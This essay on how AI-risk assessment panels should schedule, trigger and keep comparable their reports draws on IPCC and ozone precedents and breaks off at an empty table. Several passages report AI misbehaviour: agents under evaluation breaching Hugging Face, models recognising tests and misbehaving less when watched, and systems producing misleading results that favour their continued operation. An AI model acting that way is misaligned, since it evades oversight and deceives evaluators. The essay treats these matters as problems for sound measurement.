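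AI risk doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Suppose a damaging computer intrusion would take a skilled person 20 hours. An AI system that advances eightfold, from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, still can't do it unaided, so the danger barely changes. A further threefold advance, to 24-hour tasks, might put the intrusion within reach, and the danger could jump. The danger also depends on who has access to the system, how often they can try and how well the target defends itself, so better security can lower a risk even while task length keeps rising. After AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

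Other findings in the same report may move slowly, or in the opposite direction. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) found that attackers were succeeding slightly less often at prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, though they still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. The number of companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12. A judgment such as "tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities" could stay correct for many years. One schedule doesn't suit all of these findings. A panel could sort its findings by how fast they are likely to change, then update the fast ones often and leave the others to the full editions.

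### The IPCC's missing timetable

Arithmetic can help choose how often to report, but someone still has to agree to the schedule. The IPCC's member governments have spent almost three years trying to agree on dates for the seventh assessment. In Istanbul in January 2024, they decided that its synthesis report would be ready by late 2029, but they could not agree on when to publish the three working-group reports that come before it.

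They failed again in Sofia that summer and in Hangzhou in February 2025, at a session that ran more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). In Lima, in October 2025, they rejected a compromise drafted by the scientists leading the reports. For Bangkok, in March 2026, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, left the timetable off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign of flexibility, but several governments objected and the session added it. By then, some countries had stayed away and others had sent delegates with no mandate to negotiate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). They failed for the sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

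The argument is mostly about the global stocktake, a review under the Paris Agreement of the world's progress on climate change. It takes place every five years and guides countries' next emissions targets. The second one ends at a UN summit in late 2028. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), Bomzan lists the four options that remained when the Addis Ababa session broke up:

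| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Option 1 is the compromise from Lima, and option 3 comes from proposals by Saudi Arabia and India. Both set the same date for the physical science report. Under option 3, the other two reports would come out nine or ten months later than under option 1, just after the summit instead of just before it. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so its experts would have only the physical science report under all four options. The governments are arguing about which reports ministers will have at the end of the stocktake.

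The small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want all three IPCC reports in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) gives both sides' reasons in detail. Those who want the reports in 2028 see little use in publishing the evidence after countries have taken stock. Australia pointed out that IPCC reports let countries with few climate scientists take part in international meetings. Grenada and Antigua and Barbuda said the schedule was no more rushed than the last one. Sweden argued that a longer cycle would add to authors' work by giving them more literature to assess.

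Governments on the other side say the schedule is too compressed for developing countries. Kenya complained that the same few officials must handle back-to-back reviews, and called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer". South Africa and China also said their experts or reviewers needed more time. India objected that the stocktake is external to the IPCC and that no IPCC rule requires reports to be ready for it.

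The complaint about capacity is reasonable. Only 89 of the IPCC's 195 members sent representatives to Lima, and Skea said that many smaller countries had to leave Addis Ababa when the talks overran (Al-Monitor, *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock*, 2026). But many of the countries with the least capacity, including Vanuatu and Haiti, supported the faster schedule. Some of the countries asking for delay also sell a lot of oil, gas or coal, and a stocktake without a new mitigation report would put less pressure on them. Their motives are impossible to prove, and wouldn't make the argument about workload any less reasonable.

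In early December 2026 the governments resumed the Addis Ababa session online. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session reports that more than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet would make it hard to take part, and that a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 but deferred the timetable to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March.

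That deferral may have settled the question. In April, Skea had said that publishing in time for the stocktake would require a decision before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October talks. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have largely got their way without winning agreement for it, because under a consensus rule a government can delay a decision by continuing to disagree.

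The IPCC has since moved forward one year at a time, which Skea described in Lima as everyone's "worst option". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said the lack of a schedule was stressful for authors and for researchers hoping to publish papers in time for assessment. India suggested keeping the literature cut-off while making the rest of the timetable more flexible. Researchers would then know their deadline, but if approval slipped by ten months, the evidence would be ten months older on publication.

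### Tying editions to a political review

Linking the report to a scheduled decision ensures that officials will be looking for it when it arrives, and gives its authors a deadline they can't easily extend. In *Q&A* (Keating, 2026), one expert calls failing to time the IPCC's reports to the Paris Agreement's stocktake a "major historical break" that opponents would use to weaken the agreement.

Once a report can influence a decision, governments have a reason to fight over its date. Antigua and Barbuda said in Lima that the IPCC's timeline was typically a procedural matter that governments did not negotiate. The link to the stocktake has helped to change that, because a government can now weaken the evidence available to the review by delaying the report, without having to dispute its findings.

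In 2017, IPCC members noticed that their cycle of about seven years would not fit a stocktake held every five years. According to Bomzan, they considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The group they set up to choose among these options also deadlocked.

The ozone assessments are also tied to political reviews, but they have avoided this fight. The main difference is that the treaty itself sets the longest permitted interval, so the parties don't have to agree each time on whether the next assessment should be ready. A designer who wants the benefits of a political deadline should put the publication date in the founding rules and not let governments reopen it by consensus for each edition, though they could still postpone their own meeting.

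The Global Dialogue gives the UN panel's annual report a political deadline. This arrangement is closer to the ozone model, because no government has to approve a work plan. Its weakness is that the diplomatic calendar determines how much time the panel has. The next Dialogue comes only about ten months after the preliminary report, which lacked an outside review, and the panel would have to fit such a review into that period. If it can't finish a properly reviewed report before the Dialogue, it could give delegates a short update in May and publish the full edition when it is ready.

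### Reporting between editions

Short reports can keep fast-moving findings current while a panel works on its next edition. Existing bodies produce these reports in several ways, and the amount of checking varies widely.

The ozone treaty's technology panel answers the parties' requests and also publishes a progress report each year before their mid-year working meeting. Its members agree on the text among themselves, without the two external reviews that the main scientific assessment goes through. After the parties requested an investigation of CFC-11 in November 2018, the panel's task force gave a preliminary answer in six months and a final one in ten. That is quick for a global investigation of an illegal source, but the request itself came six months after atmospheric scientists published their finding in May 2018, because the parties had to wait for their annual meeting to make it.

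Since 2023, Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and a large group of colleagues have updated the IPCC's main numbers every year, independently of the IPCC, in a paper called *Indicators of Global Climate Change*. They recalculate quantities such as greenhouse gas emissions and human-caused warming, keeping as close as they can to the methods of the last IPCC assessment. The paper for 2024 passed journal peer review and appeared in June 2025, about six months after the year ended.

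Forster and colleagues' estimate of the remaining carbon budget shows why this is useful. The IPCC had estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues put the figure at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. Emissions over those five years explain a little over half of the fall, and revised estimates explain the rest. A negotiator who only subtracted emissions from the IPCC's figure would have greatly overestimated the remaining budget.

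This is probably the best model for the numerical part of an AI assessment, because the authors don't need any government's permission and don't reopen the broad judgments. But it depends on having agreed methods to repeat, which AI researchers mostly lack.

Medical researchers go further with living systematic reviews. In a systematic review, they decide in advance which studies to look for and how to combine them. In a living one, they also keep searching, often every month, and revise the result when an important study appears. The World Health Organization updated its guideline on COVID-19 drugs this way. An update can appear within weeks of a new trial, and researchers check each study against the same criteria, though journals don't always peer-review small revisions.

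Living reviews suit narrow questions that many similar studies address. "How much does access to an AI model help novices with laboratory tasks?" might qualify, but "How dangerous is AI?" is too broad. Repeated updating also raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and researchers test the accumulating data at the usual 5% significance level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but with five tests at equal intervals, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Living reviews therefore need stricter thresholds, or they will sometimes report changes that later disappear.

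The Safety Report's key updates depend much more on judgment. The chair and a small writing group prepared the second one, with only technical feedback from the Expert Advisory Panel. It came out on 25 November 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). It was a good length for busy officials and kept to one subject. But readers of the January 2025 edition waited about nine months for the first update, then received the second in November and another full edition the following February. Updates in May and September would have spread the same work more usefully.

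The UN panel's thematic brief of 21 September 2026 was a response to a breach in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR published an independent investigation in August, and the panel's brief came out about two months after the breach. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will remain controllable.

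Producing the brief in two months was impressively fast for 40 people, and UN officials had no power to approve the findings. But the panel released it as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be available while world leaders were gathering in New York. That was reasonable, provided that a corrected version follows and marks what changed. The panel was less careful in its announcement than in the conclusions it summarised. Officials are likely to remember its statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" longer than the qualifications, and that is a lot to infer from one incident, even with wider research behind it.

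| Report | Typical delay | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone technology panel's reports | Yearly; about six to ten months for the CFC-11 request | The panel's own members |
| *Indicators of Global Climate Change* | About six months after the year covered | Journal reviewers |
| Living systematic review | Weeks to months after a new study | Authors following a set method, often with journal reviewers |
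| Safety Report key update | About nine and ten months after the January 2025 edition | Writing group and chair, with technical feedback from advisers |
| UN panel's first thematic brief | About two months after the incident | Panel members, before final editing |

### Trigger rules and how they misfire

The UN panel can choose the subjects of its briefs, which keeps it flexible, but outsiders can't tell why one event gets a brief and another doesn't. A panel that looks into an American company's accident and ignores a Chinese one, or the reverse, will have trouble showing that it was fair. A trigger rule, which states in advance which events will lead to a brief, would help, though such rules are harder to write than they look.

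A panel could publish a brief whenever a key measure of capability has doubled since the last edition. At the current pace, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would alone trigger a brief every four to seven months. The rule would then work like a fixed schedule, and a panel that tracked several such measures would be writing almost constantly. With a threshold of an eightfold increase, the panel would publish a brief every 12 to 21 months, by which time an annual edition would already have covered the change.

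A better rule would be to publish a brief when a measure falls outside the range that the last edition forecast, so that steady growth would not trigger one. But if the panel tracks 20 independent measures and gives each a range that should contain the result 95% of the time, the probability that at least one falls outside its range by chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With five measures and 99% ranges, it is about 5%. The rule therefore works only with a short list and wide ranges, and it would miss anything that the panel had not thought to measure.

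A rule based on damage, such as *publish a brief when an AI incident causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in losses*, is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it would trigger reports late. The July breach mattered mainly because of how the agents behaved, and a panel that waited for large losses might have said nothing about it. The same rule could also force the panel to investigate an expensive but ordinary software failure just because the product contained AI.

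Developers' own disclosures come earlier, so the panel could publish a brief whenever a company reports that it cannot rule out that a model would help someone build biological weapons. By late 2025, three leading developers had made such reports within a few months of each other, so the panel would have written three similar briefs. The rule would also give companies a reason to word their test results to avoid triggering a brief, and a panel that depends on voluntary disclosure should avoid penalizing it.

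Ten member states could trigger a brief by requesting one. Government requests worked for CFC-11, apart from the wait for the annual meeting. Accepting requests by letter at any time would avoid that delay. Governments might ask about their rivals' companies and never about their own, so requests should need support from several regions. They should not need consensus, which would be a mistake, as the IPCC's timetable has shown.

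The most relevant test for publishing a brief is whether new evidence would change a main conclusion the panel gave governments in its last edition, or the confidence placed in that conclusion. This test covers surprises of any kind and excludes events that are dramatic but don't affect the conclusions. But it relies on the panel's judgment, and members may be slow to admit that their last report needs changing.

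Even a panel with good judgment would raise false alarms. If 30 events a year look as if they might matter and only two do, a panel that recognises both but also reacts to a quarter of the other 28 will publish nine briefs, seven of them unnecessary. If each brief takes two months, work on them would overlap for much of the year. Readers would soon learn to ignore the briefs. A more selective panel would risk missing one of the two events that mattered.

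Splitting the response into two steps would make mistakes less harmful. Any five of the 40 members could require a one-page note within two weeks, limited to whether the event changes a published conclusion. The panel would answer "yes", "no" or "not yet known". If the answer was "yes", it would then write a full brief. If the answer was "not yet known", it would give a date for looking again. Publishing the "no" answers as well would let outsiders see whether the panel treats similar events alike. After the July breach, an honest first answer would probably have been "not yet known", since METR's investigation did not appear until August. Officials would at least have known that the panel was looking into it and when to expect an answer.

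## Keeping measures comparable while the evidence changes

A figure can differ between two editions because the world changed, because scientists learned more about the world, or because the panel changed its method of measurement. Only the first two can justify a change of policy. Ozone scientists have excellent instruments and decades of practice at telling these causes apart, but changes to one formula still hid a steadily worsening forecast from 2006 to 2018.

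### Ozone's two yardsticks

The ozone-depleting potential (ODP) of a gas is the ozone loss caused by emitting a given mass of it, divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1. Scientists multiply a gas's emissions by its ODP to get what NOAA calls a CFC-11-equivalent, so they can add up the effects of different gases.

Weighting by ozone depletion potential (ODP) can considerably change the size of a measured increase. Between 2009 and 2019, manufacturers increased the mass of ozone-depleting substances they used as feedstocks (ingredients for other chemicals) by 75%. Weighted by ODP, the increase was only 41%, because the fastest growth was in a gas with a low ODP (Daniel, Reimann and colleagues, 2022, *Scenarios and Information for Policymakers*, a chapter of the 2022 ozone assessment).

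Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) measures how much chlorine and bromine is available in the stratosphere to destroy ozone. The formula is:

EESC = *k* × (sum of *n f ρ* over chlorine + *α* × sum of *n f ρ* over bromine)

For each gas, *n* is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule, and *ρ* is what the gas's concentration in the stratosphere would be if none of it had broken down. The ratio *f* is the fraction of the gas that has broken down divided by the same fraction for CFC-11, which is *k*. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine, so *α*, its weight relative to chlorine, is usually 60 or 65. Assessors use EESC to estimate when chlorine and bromine will return to their 1980 level, a common benchmark for the ozone layer's recovery.

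Both yardsticks have outlasted most of the chemicals they were designed for. When manufacturers replaced CFCs with other gases, scientists measured the new gases' properties and included them in the same calculations. The yardsticks can also cover substances that the treaty doesn't control. NOAA reports, for example, that human emissions of nitrous oxide in 2020 had more than twice the ozone-depleting potential of that year's CFC emissions. The comparisons work because all these gases damage the same ozone layer, and a molecule of CFC-11 behaves as it did in 1987.

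The Montreal Protocol has its own list of ozone depletion potentials. Daniel and colleagues print those values next to newer scientific estimates, so readers can see how far they differ. An AI regulator could likewise keep a fixed legal threshold while the panel publishes its best current estimate beside it.

### How a better formula hid a trend

EESC has been less stable than ODP because scientists have revised its formula several times. *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the return date for the middle latitudes from the gas concentrations in five successive assessments, using the 2022 formula for all of them.

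| Edition | Return date as published | Return date with the 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2049 | 2053.5 |
| 2010 | Between 2046 and 2050 | 2056.9 |
| 2014 | Between 2046 and 2050 | 2059.4 |
| 2018 | Between 2046 and 2050 | 2061.9 |
| 2022 | 2066 | 2066.0 |

The date slipped by two to four years in every edition, but revisions to the formula happened to cancel out the delays. Someone who read the first four editions would therefore have thought the outlook was steady and been shocked by the fifth.

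The 2022 formula, which follows *A refined method for calculating equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine* (Engel, Bönisch and colleagues, 2018), better reflects how long gases take to break down as they move through the stratosphere. But the change of formula alone delays the projected return by more than a decade.

Using one formula reduces the total slip from 17 years to 12.6, and much of the remaining slip comes from new knowledge. Lickley and colleagues attribute about four years to better estimates of "banks", the gas stored in old equipment and foam, and about three and a half to revised estimates of how long certain gases last in the atmosphere. About three more come from underestimated emissions of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial chemical. Governments can reduce those emissions but can't change how long a gas lasts in the air.

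The 2018 assessment handled the transition well, using the old formula in the main text and showing results from the new one in an appendix. This let the 2022 assessment report a like-for-like slip of four years since the previous edition. Daniel and colleagues acknowledged that the new formula made direct comparison with editions before 2018 difficult. Lickley and colleagues supplied that comparison two years later, although all five of them had worked on the 2022 chapter. A panel that changes a formula should publish results from both versions for one edition and recalculate the earlier results at the same time, which means keeping the old data in a usable form.

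### Why AI has no equivalent

AI systems cause harm through different mechanisms. A system that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network and one that gives a suicidal teenager bad advice may be built on the same model, but no formula converts one harm into the other.

Even a single kind of harm is hard to measure this way, because the harm depends on a system's users and targets as well as on the system itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify how their systems might fail, while general-purpose AI operates in settings that nobody can list in advance.

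The computing power used to train a model is probably the closest thing AI has to a physical measure. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model do more computation before it answers. The same amount of training therefore yields different capabilities in different years. Relying on training compute alone would be like counting tonnes of gas without knowing how much ozone a tonne of each gas destroys.

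### What happens to tests over time

Assessors mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark saturates when most leading systems score near the top, so it can no longer distinguish between them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was created because models had scored above 90% on popular older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

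Small differences between high test scores mean little. If a model scores 97% on a 500-question test, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models could easily be chance.

A model that always fails the same 3% of questions also gets the same single-try score as one that has a 3% chance of failing any question. If a question counted only when answered correctly five times in a row, the first model would still score 97%, but the second would score about 86%. This stricter score is usually more informative for someone who relies on an AI system every day. A panel should report both scores, because switching from the single-try score to the stricter one between editions would look like a sudden loss of ability.

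Averages can also hide weaknesses that persist. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rose. In an earlier round of that testing, every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. Bengio and colleagues had listed counting objects in an image as a weakness in February. A panel that reported only overall scores would have missed how little counting had improved.

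Systems that recognise tests are a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues say such systems have become more common, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading systems are getting better at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. A rise in test recognition can create a false trend. For example, a model might break its instructions 10% of the time in ordinary use but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8.2%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 2.8%. The measured rate would fall by about two-thirds, making the successor look safer even though it treats real users the same way.

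Evaluators should report how often a system shows signs of recognising a test, alongside how often it misbehaves. A system may recognise a test without mentioning it, so these signs are imperfect. Monitoring after release is a valuable check, because an improvement in test results that never appears in real use is probably false.

### Linking old tests to new ones

A panel can replace a saturated test without losing the trend if some systems take both the old test and the new one. Psychologists developed the method, called item response theory, for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each system an ability *θ* and each question, or item, a difficulty *b*. The probability that the system answers correctly is:

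*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding. The value of *a* determines how sharply the item separates systems. If *a* is large, a system slightly below the required ability nearly always fails, and one slightly above it nearly always succeeds.

In a simple example, every item on the old test is equally difficult and *a* is 1. The panel sets the test's difficulty at 0, which fixes the zero point of the scale. System A scores 73% on this test, so its ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. System B scores 88%, so its ability is about 2.

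Both systems then take a new test, where A scores 12% and B scores 27%. These scores mean that A's ability is 2 below the new test's difficulty and B's is 1 below, so both results put the new difficulty at 3. A year later, system C takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 4.

| System | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
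| C | 98% (predicted) | 73% | 4 |

On the common scale, C is 2 units ahead of B, so its odds of answering any given item correctly are about seven times as high. Someone comparing only the headline scores, 88% in one edition and 73% in the next, might conclude that AI had got worse. The old test would also have been poor at tracking further progress, because a system with an ability of 5 would beat C by only one percentage point on it, compared with 15 on the new test.

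The link depends on accurate scores from the systems that took both tests. If A and B had memorised some of the old answers during training, their scores on that test could overstate their ability by 1 unit. The panel would then set the new test's difficulty 1 unit too high and overstate the ability of C and every later system by the same amount. The results for A and B would still be consistent with each other, so they would not reveal the mistake.

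Random errors also build up over a chain of tests. If each link between consecutive tests has an independent standard error of 0.3, the standard error after nine links is 0.3 × √9, or 0.9. A panel that replaced its test every year would therefore have trouble comparing its first edition with its tenth. It can limit the error by running a few old systems on every new test. Models with downloadable weights are best for this purpose because a developer can't withdraw them.

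*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of items in maths and coding tests from 12 models, then repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On average, the new estimates had correlations of at least 0.97 with the originals. This is encouraging, because it means the estimates didn't depend heavily on any one model. But a correlation stays the same if every difficulty shifts by an equal amount, so this check would miss a uniform shift, which memorised answers can cause.

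### What the existing scales can and cannot compare

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats each benchmark roughly as one large item and combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model. This is very useful for tracking general progress, since hardly any models have been tested on all the same benchmarks.

The units have no meaning outside the index, though. A ten-point rise doesn't mean that a system is a certain percentage more capable, let alone that it is more dangerous. Epoch re-estimates the whole scale at once, so new results can also change the scores of old models. An assessment that cites the index should give the date of the version it used and take every score in a comparison from that version.

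A model that does better overall can also do worse at a particular skill, which a single score doesn't show. On *HumanSightBench*, Qwen-3.8-Max scored below Seed-Evolving on counting and visual reasoning, and GPT-6-Astra trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. A panel assessing a risk that depends on one skill needs a measure of that skill.

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks at which AI systems succeed half the time. They use a more meaningful unit, the working time of a human expert. An official can understand "a four-hour job" without knowing anything about the test, and an hour will be the same length in 2046. This unit is probably the closest AI equivalent to CFC-11, the reference chemical against which ozone assessments compare other ozone-depleting substances.

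But these horizons mostly describe software tasks that a computer can grade, and ordinary work is often messier. Success half the time is also too low a standard for many uses. If a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours and *a* is 0.6 for each doubling of task length, it would succeed at least 90% of the time only on tasks of about 38 minutes or less. If *a* changed between generations of models, the 50% and 90% horizons would grow at different rates.

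Time horizons can also saturate. When a system completes nearly all of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its limit lies, so METR has to estimate its horizon from the assumed shape of the curve. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because human experts have to do them too. A panel should mark any horizon beyond the longest well-tested tasks as an extrapolation and give a range instead of a single number.

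### Changes of definition and scope

Changing a definition can make a series of assessments as hard to compare as changing a formula can. Bengio and colleagues were open about narrowing their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. But they kept sections on jobs and human autonomy, so deciding which risks counted as emerging was partly a matter of judgment. The absence of bias and privacy from that edition does not mean that those problems have become less serious.

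The frontier also moves, and a capability that only the most advanced system has this year may be available in a cheap, downloadable model two years later. An assessment that strictly covered the frontier would then drop the risk just as many more people became able to cause it. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this by including a section on models with downloadable weights. Future editions should go further and follow each risk in the series, wherever the capability has spread, until there is evidence that the risk has declined.

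Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's description of AI leaves out the people who build it, which will make it harder for policymakers to hold them accountable. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the second in its AI Act a year later. The UN panel uses neither phrase and doesn't mention objectives at all.

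Salvaggio is right about the wording but probably overstates its effect. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's report identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The report also discusses the concentration of AI development in a few companies. Salvaggio links the definition to Bengio's concern about existential risk, but this link is speculative because 40 people agreed on the text.

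The omission could matter more in later editions. If the panel starts counting AI incidents and defines AI only by what the machine does, it may count a chatbot that behaves unexpectedly but miss a company that recklessly puts a working chatbot in charge of medical advice. The panel could fix this by adding a sentence about developers and deployers to its definition and recording both for every incident.

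### A fixed core of questions

A panel can't keep everything constant in a field that changes this quickly, and it shouldn't try. It could instead answer the same short list of questions in every edition and leave the rest of the report free to change. The core might include:

- What is the longest software task that the best public system completes in half of its attempts, and in 90% of them?
- How much does access to that system improve novices' success at a fixed set of laboratory tasks?
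- In realistic tests, how often do leading systems break explicit instructions, and how often do they show signs of recognising the test?
- How many people use a general-purpose AI system at least once a week?
- How many leading developers let outsiders test their models before release?

The panel should keep the wording and definitions of its questions constant, but it can change the tests it uses to answer them. When a test saturates, the panel can link a new one to it. If a question becomes outdated, the panel should answer both the old version and its replacement in one edition before dropping the old one, as the 2018 ozone assessment did with its formulas. The panel should also publish an answer even when there is no new evidence, because readers can easily mistake a missing answer for good news.

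A fixed core of questions would have drawbacks. A list written in 2016 might have included image recognition and missed AI agents, and members may resent answering questions they no longer find interesting. Ten core questions are probably enough. The changing part of the report can cover new developments, and a question that proves useful there for two or three editions can move into the core.

### How the atmosphere exposed hidden emissions

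All these methods depend on the panel being able to get the evidence. In the ozone system, scientists can measure the air to check what countries report.

The average CFC-11 molecule lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere. If all emissions stopped, the concentration would fall by about 1.9% a year, so a slower fall means that someone is still releasing the gas. Some releases were expected, because old refrigerators and foam leak. But Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the fall had slowed and attributed this to new, unreported production in eastern Asia, which led the treaty parties to ask for an investigation in 2018. Measurements from several sites later traced a large fraction of the unexpected emissions to eastern China. According to NOAA, global CFC-11 emissions fell after 2018, to about 45,000 tonnes a year in 2019 and 2020. Monitoring has too many gaps to show whether all the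 unexpected emissions have stopped.

The assessments had been making this kind of cheating harder to see. From 2006 to 2018 they treated countries' production reports as accurate. When the air contained more CFC-11 than projected, they inferred that old equipment was leaking faster. That implied the stored gas would run out sooner, so they moved the projected recovery to an earlier date, as Lickley and colleagues found. Evidence that could have pointed to illegal production had made the forecast more optimistic. The 2022 assessment corrected this by allowing that reported production might be wrong.

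The treaty parties also asked for the 2022 assessment to compare reported emissions with emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements. For HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, the measurements implied emissions of 17,200 tonnes in 2019, while estimates based partly on official reports put them at 2,200 tonnes. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, the treaty exempts feedstocks because its negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. However, Daniel and colleagues put the losses at around 2% to 4%.

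These checks need funding even when conditions are improving. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

### Why the ozone panels can use industry experts

Air samples can show that someone is producing a gas, but the ozone treaty's technology panel relies on its industry experts to explain why a factory would want it and how quickly it could switch to a substitute. Knowledge of manufacturing helped the panel's task force identify foam as the likely use for the new CFC-11.

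These experts serve as individuals and must disclose their interests. Disclosure helps, but independent measurement is a stronger protection. If industry experts falsely claimed that a gas was no longer produced, atmospheric scientists could eventually prove them wrong. The industry experts' claims about costs are harder to check, so the panel needs members from rival companies and from firms that sell substitutes.

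### What AI assessors can see

AI assessors need company expertise just as much, but they have far fewer ways to check it. Eighteen industry organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed drafts of the 2026 Safety Report. They could correct technical mistakes, and the writers were free to reject their comments. But reviewing a draft doesn't oblige a company to disclose test results the writers don't know about.

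Some of the most important evidence concerns models the public can't use. The UN panel says leading developers have begun restricting the deployment of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. This may well be responsible, but it means outsiders have the most difficulty studying the systems that worry developers most. The panel adds that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

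Incidents are only somewhat easier to see. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks, citing security analyses by AI companies. Those companies have the best view of their own users, but they can miss attackers who use other models, and they choose what to publish. The July breach at Hugging Face affected a company other than the developer. If AI agents had caused the same trouble entirely within the developer's own network, a panel might never have heard about it.

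| What assessors need to know | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | Scientists can sample the air | Outsiders can test public models but depend on developers for unreleased ones |
| Whether reports are accurate | Scientists compare them with measured concentrations | Evaluators can repeat a developer's tests only if they have access |
| Where an incident began | Regional measurements can narrow down the source | Victims, developers and investigators may each hold part of the record |
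| What is technically feasible | Industry experts work on the technology panel | Company staff review drafts or share results voluntarily |

Some evidence about AI comes from sources that companies don't control. Satellite images and electricity records can help outsiders estimate a data centre's computing power, and security firms can examine the systems of cyberattack victims. These sources are worth developing, but they show little about how an unreleased model behaves, so someone outside the company also has to test it.

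Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and "tiered" disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. A developer could publish a summary of its tests, show the full results to a few panel members in confidence, and let an independent evaluator work directly with the model. The evaluator wouldn't need to repeat every test. If a developer had misreported 10% of its results, rechecking 20 of them at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

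Readers can't check a conclusion that depends on confidential evidence. The panel should label each such conclusion, name who did the test and say whether anyone outside the company repeated it. It should also publish what access it requested and which developers refused. Then, if a company shares its results one year and withholds them the next, readers will know that a drop in reported problems may only reflect the missing data.

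## Stopping the last report from anchoring the next

People writing a new edition usually start from the old one, which some of them wrote. They keep its headings, its main figures and often its sentences. Some continuity is right, because old evidence still has value. Anchoring means giving an earlier published conclusion more weight than its evidence warrants.

Suppose the last edition concluded from 12 studies that access to an AI model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points. Four new studies of the same size and quality find a gain of 30 points. A panel that pools all 16 should report 15 points, which is closer to the old figure than to the new one because three-quarters of the evidence is old. But if the members think a change from 10 to 15 is too abrupt and settle on 12.5, they have in effect counted the old studies twice.

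Old AI studies also lose relevance as models change. If the 12 studies tested models that hardly anyone still uses, the panel might count each as a quarter of a new study, and the pooled estimate would rise to about 21 points. Reasonable people could choose a different discount, so the panel should publish the one it used.

### A climate estimate that lasted for decades

The best-known suspected case of anchoring concerns climate sensitivity, how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. In 1979 a group chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it for the US National Academy of Sciences. The more realistic climate models of the time gave 2 to 3.5 °C. The group widened the range to 1.5 to 4.5 °C to allow for errors in the models.

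| Year | Assessment | Range for climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
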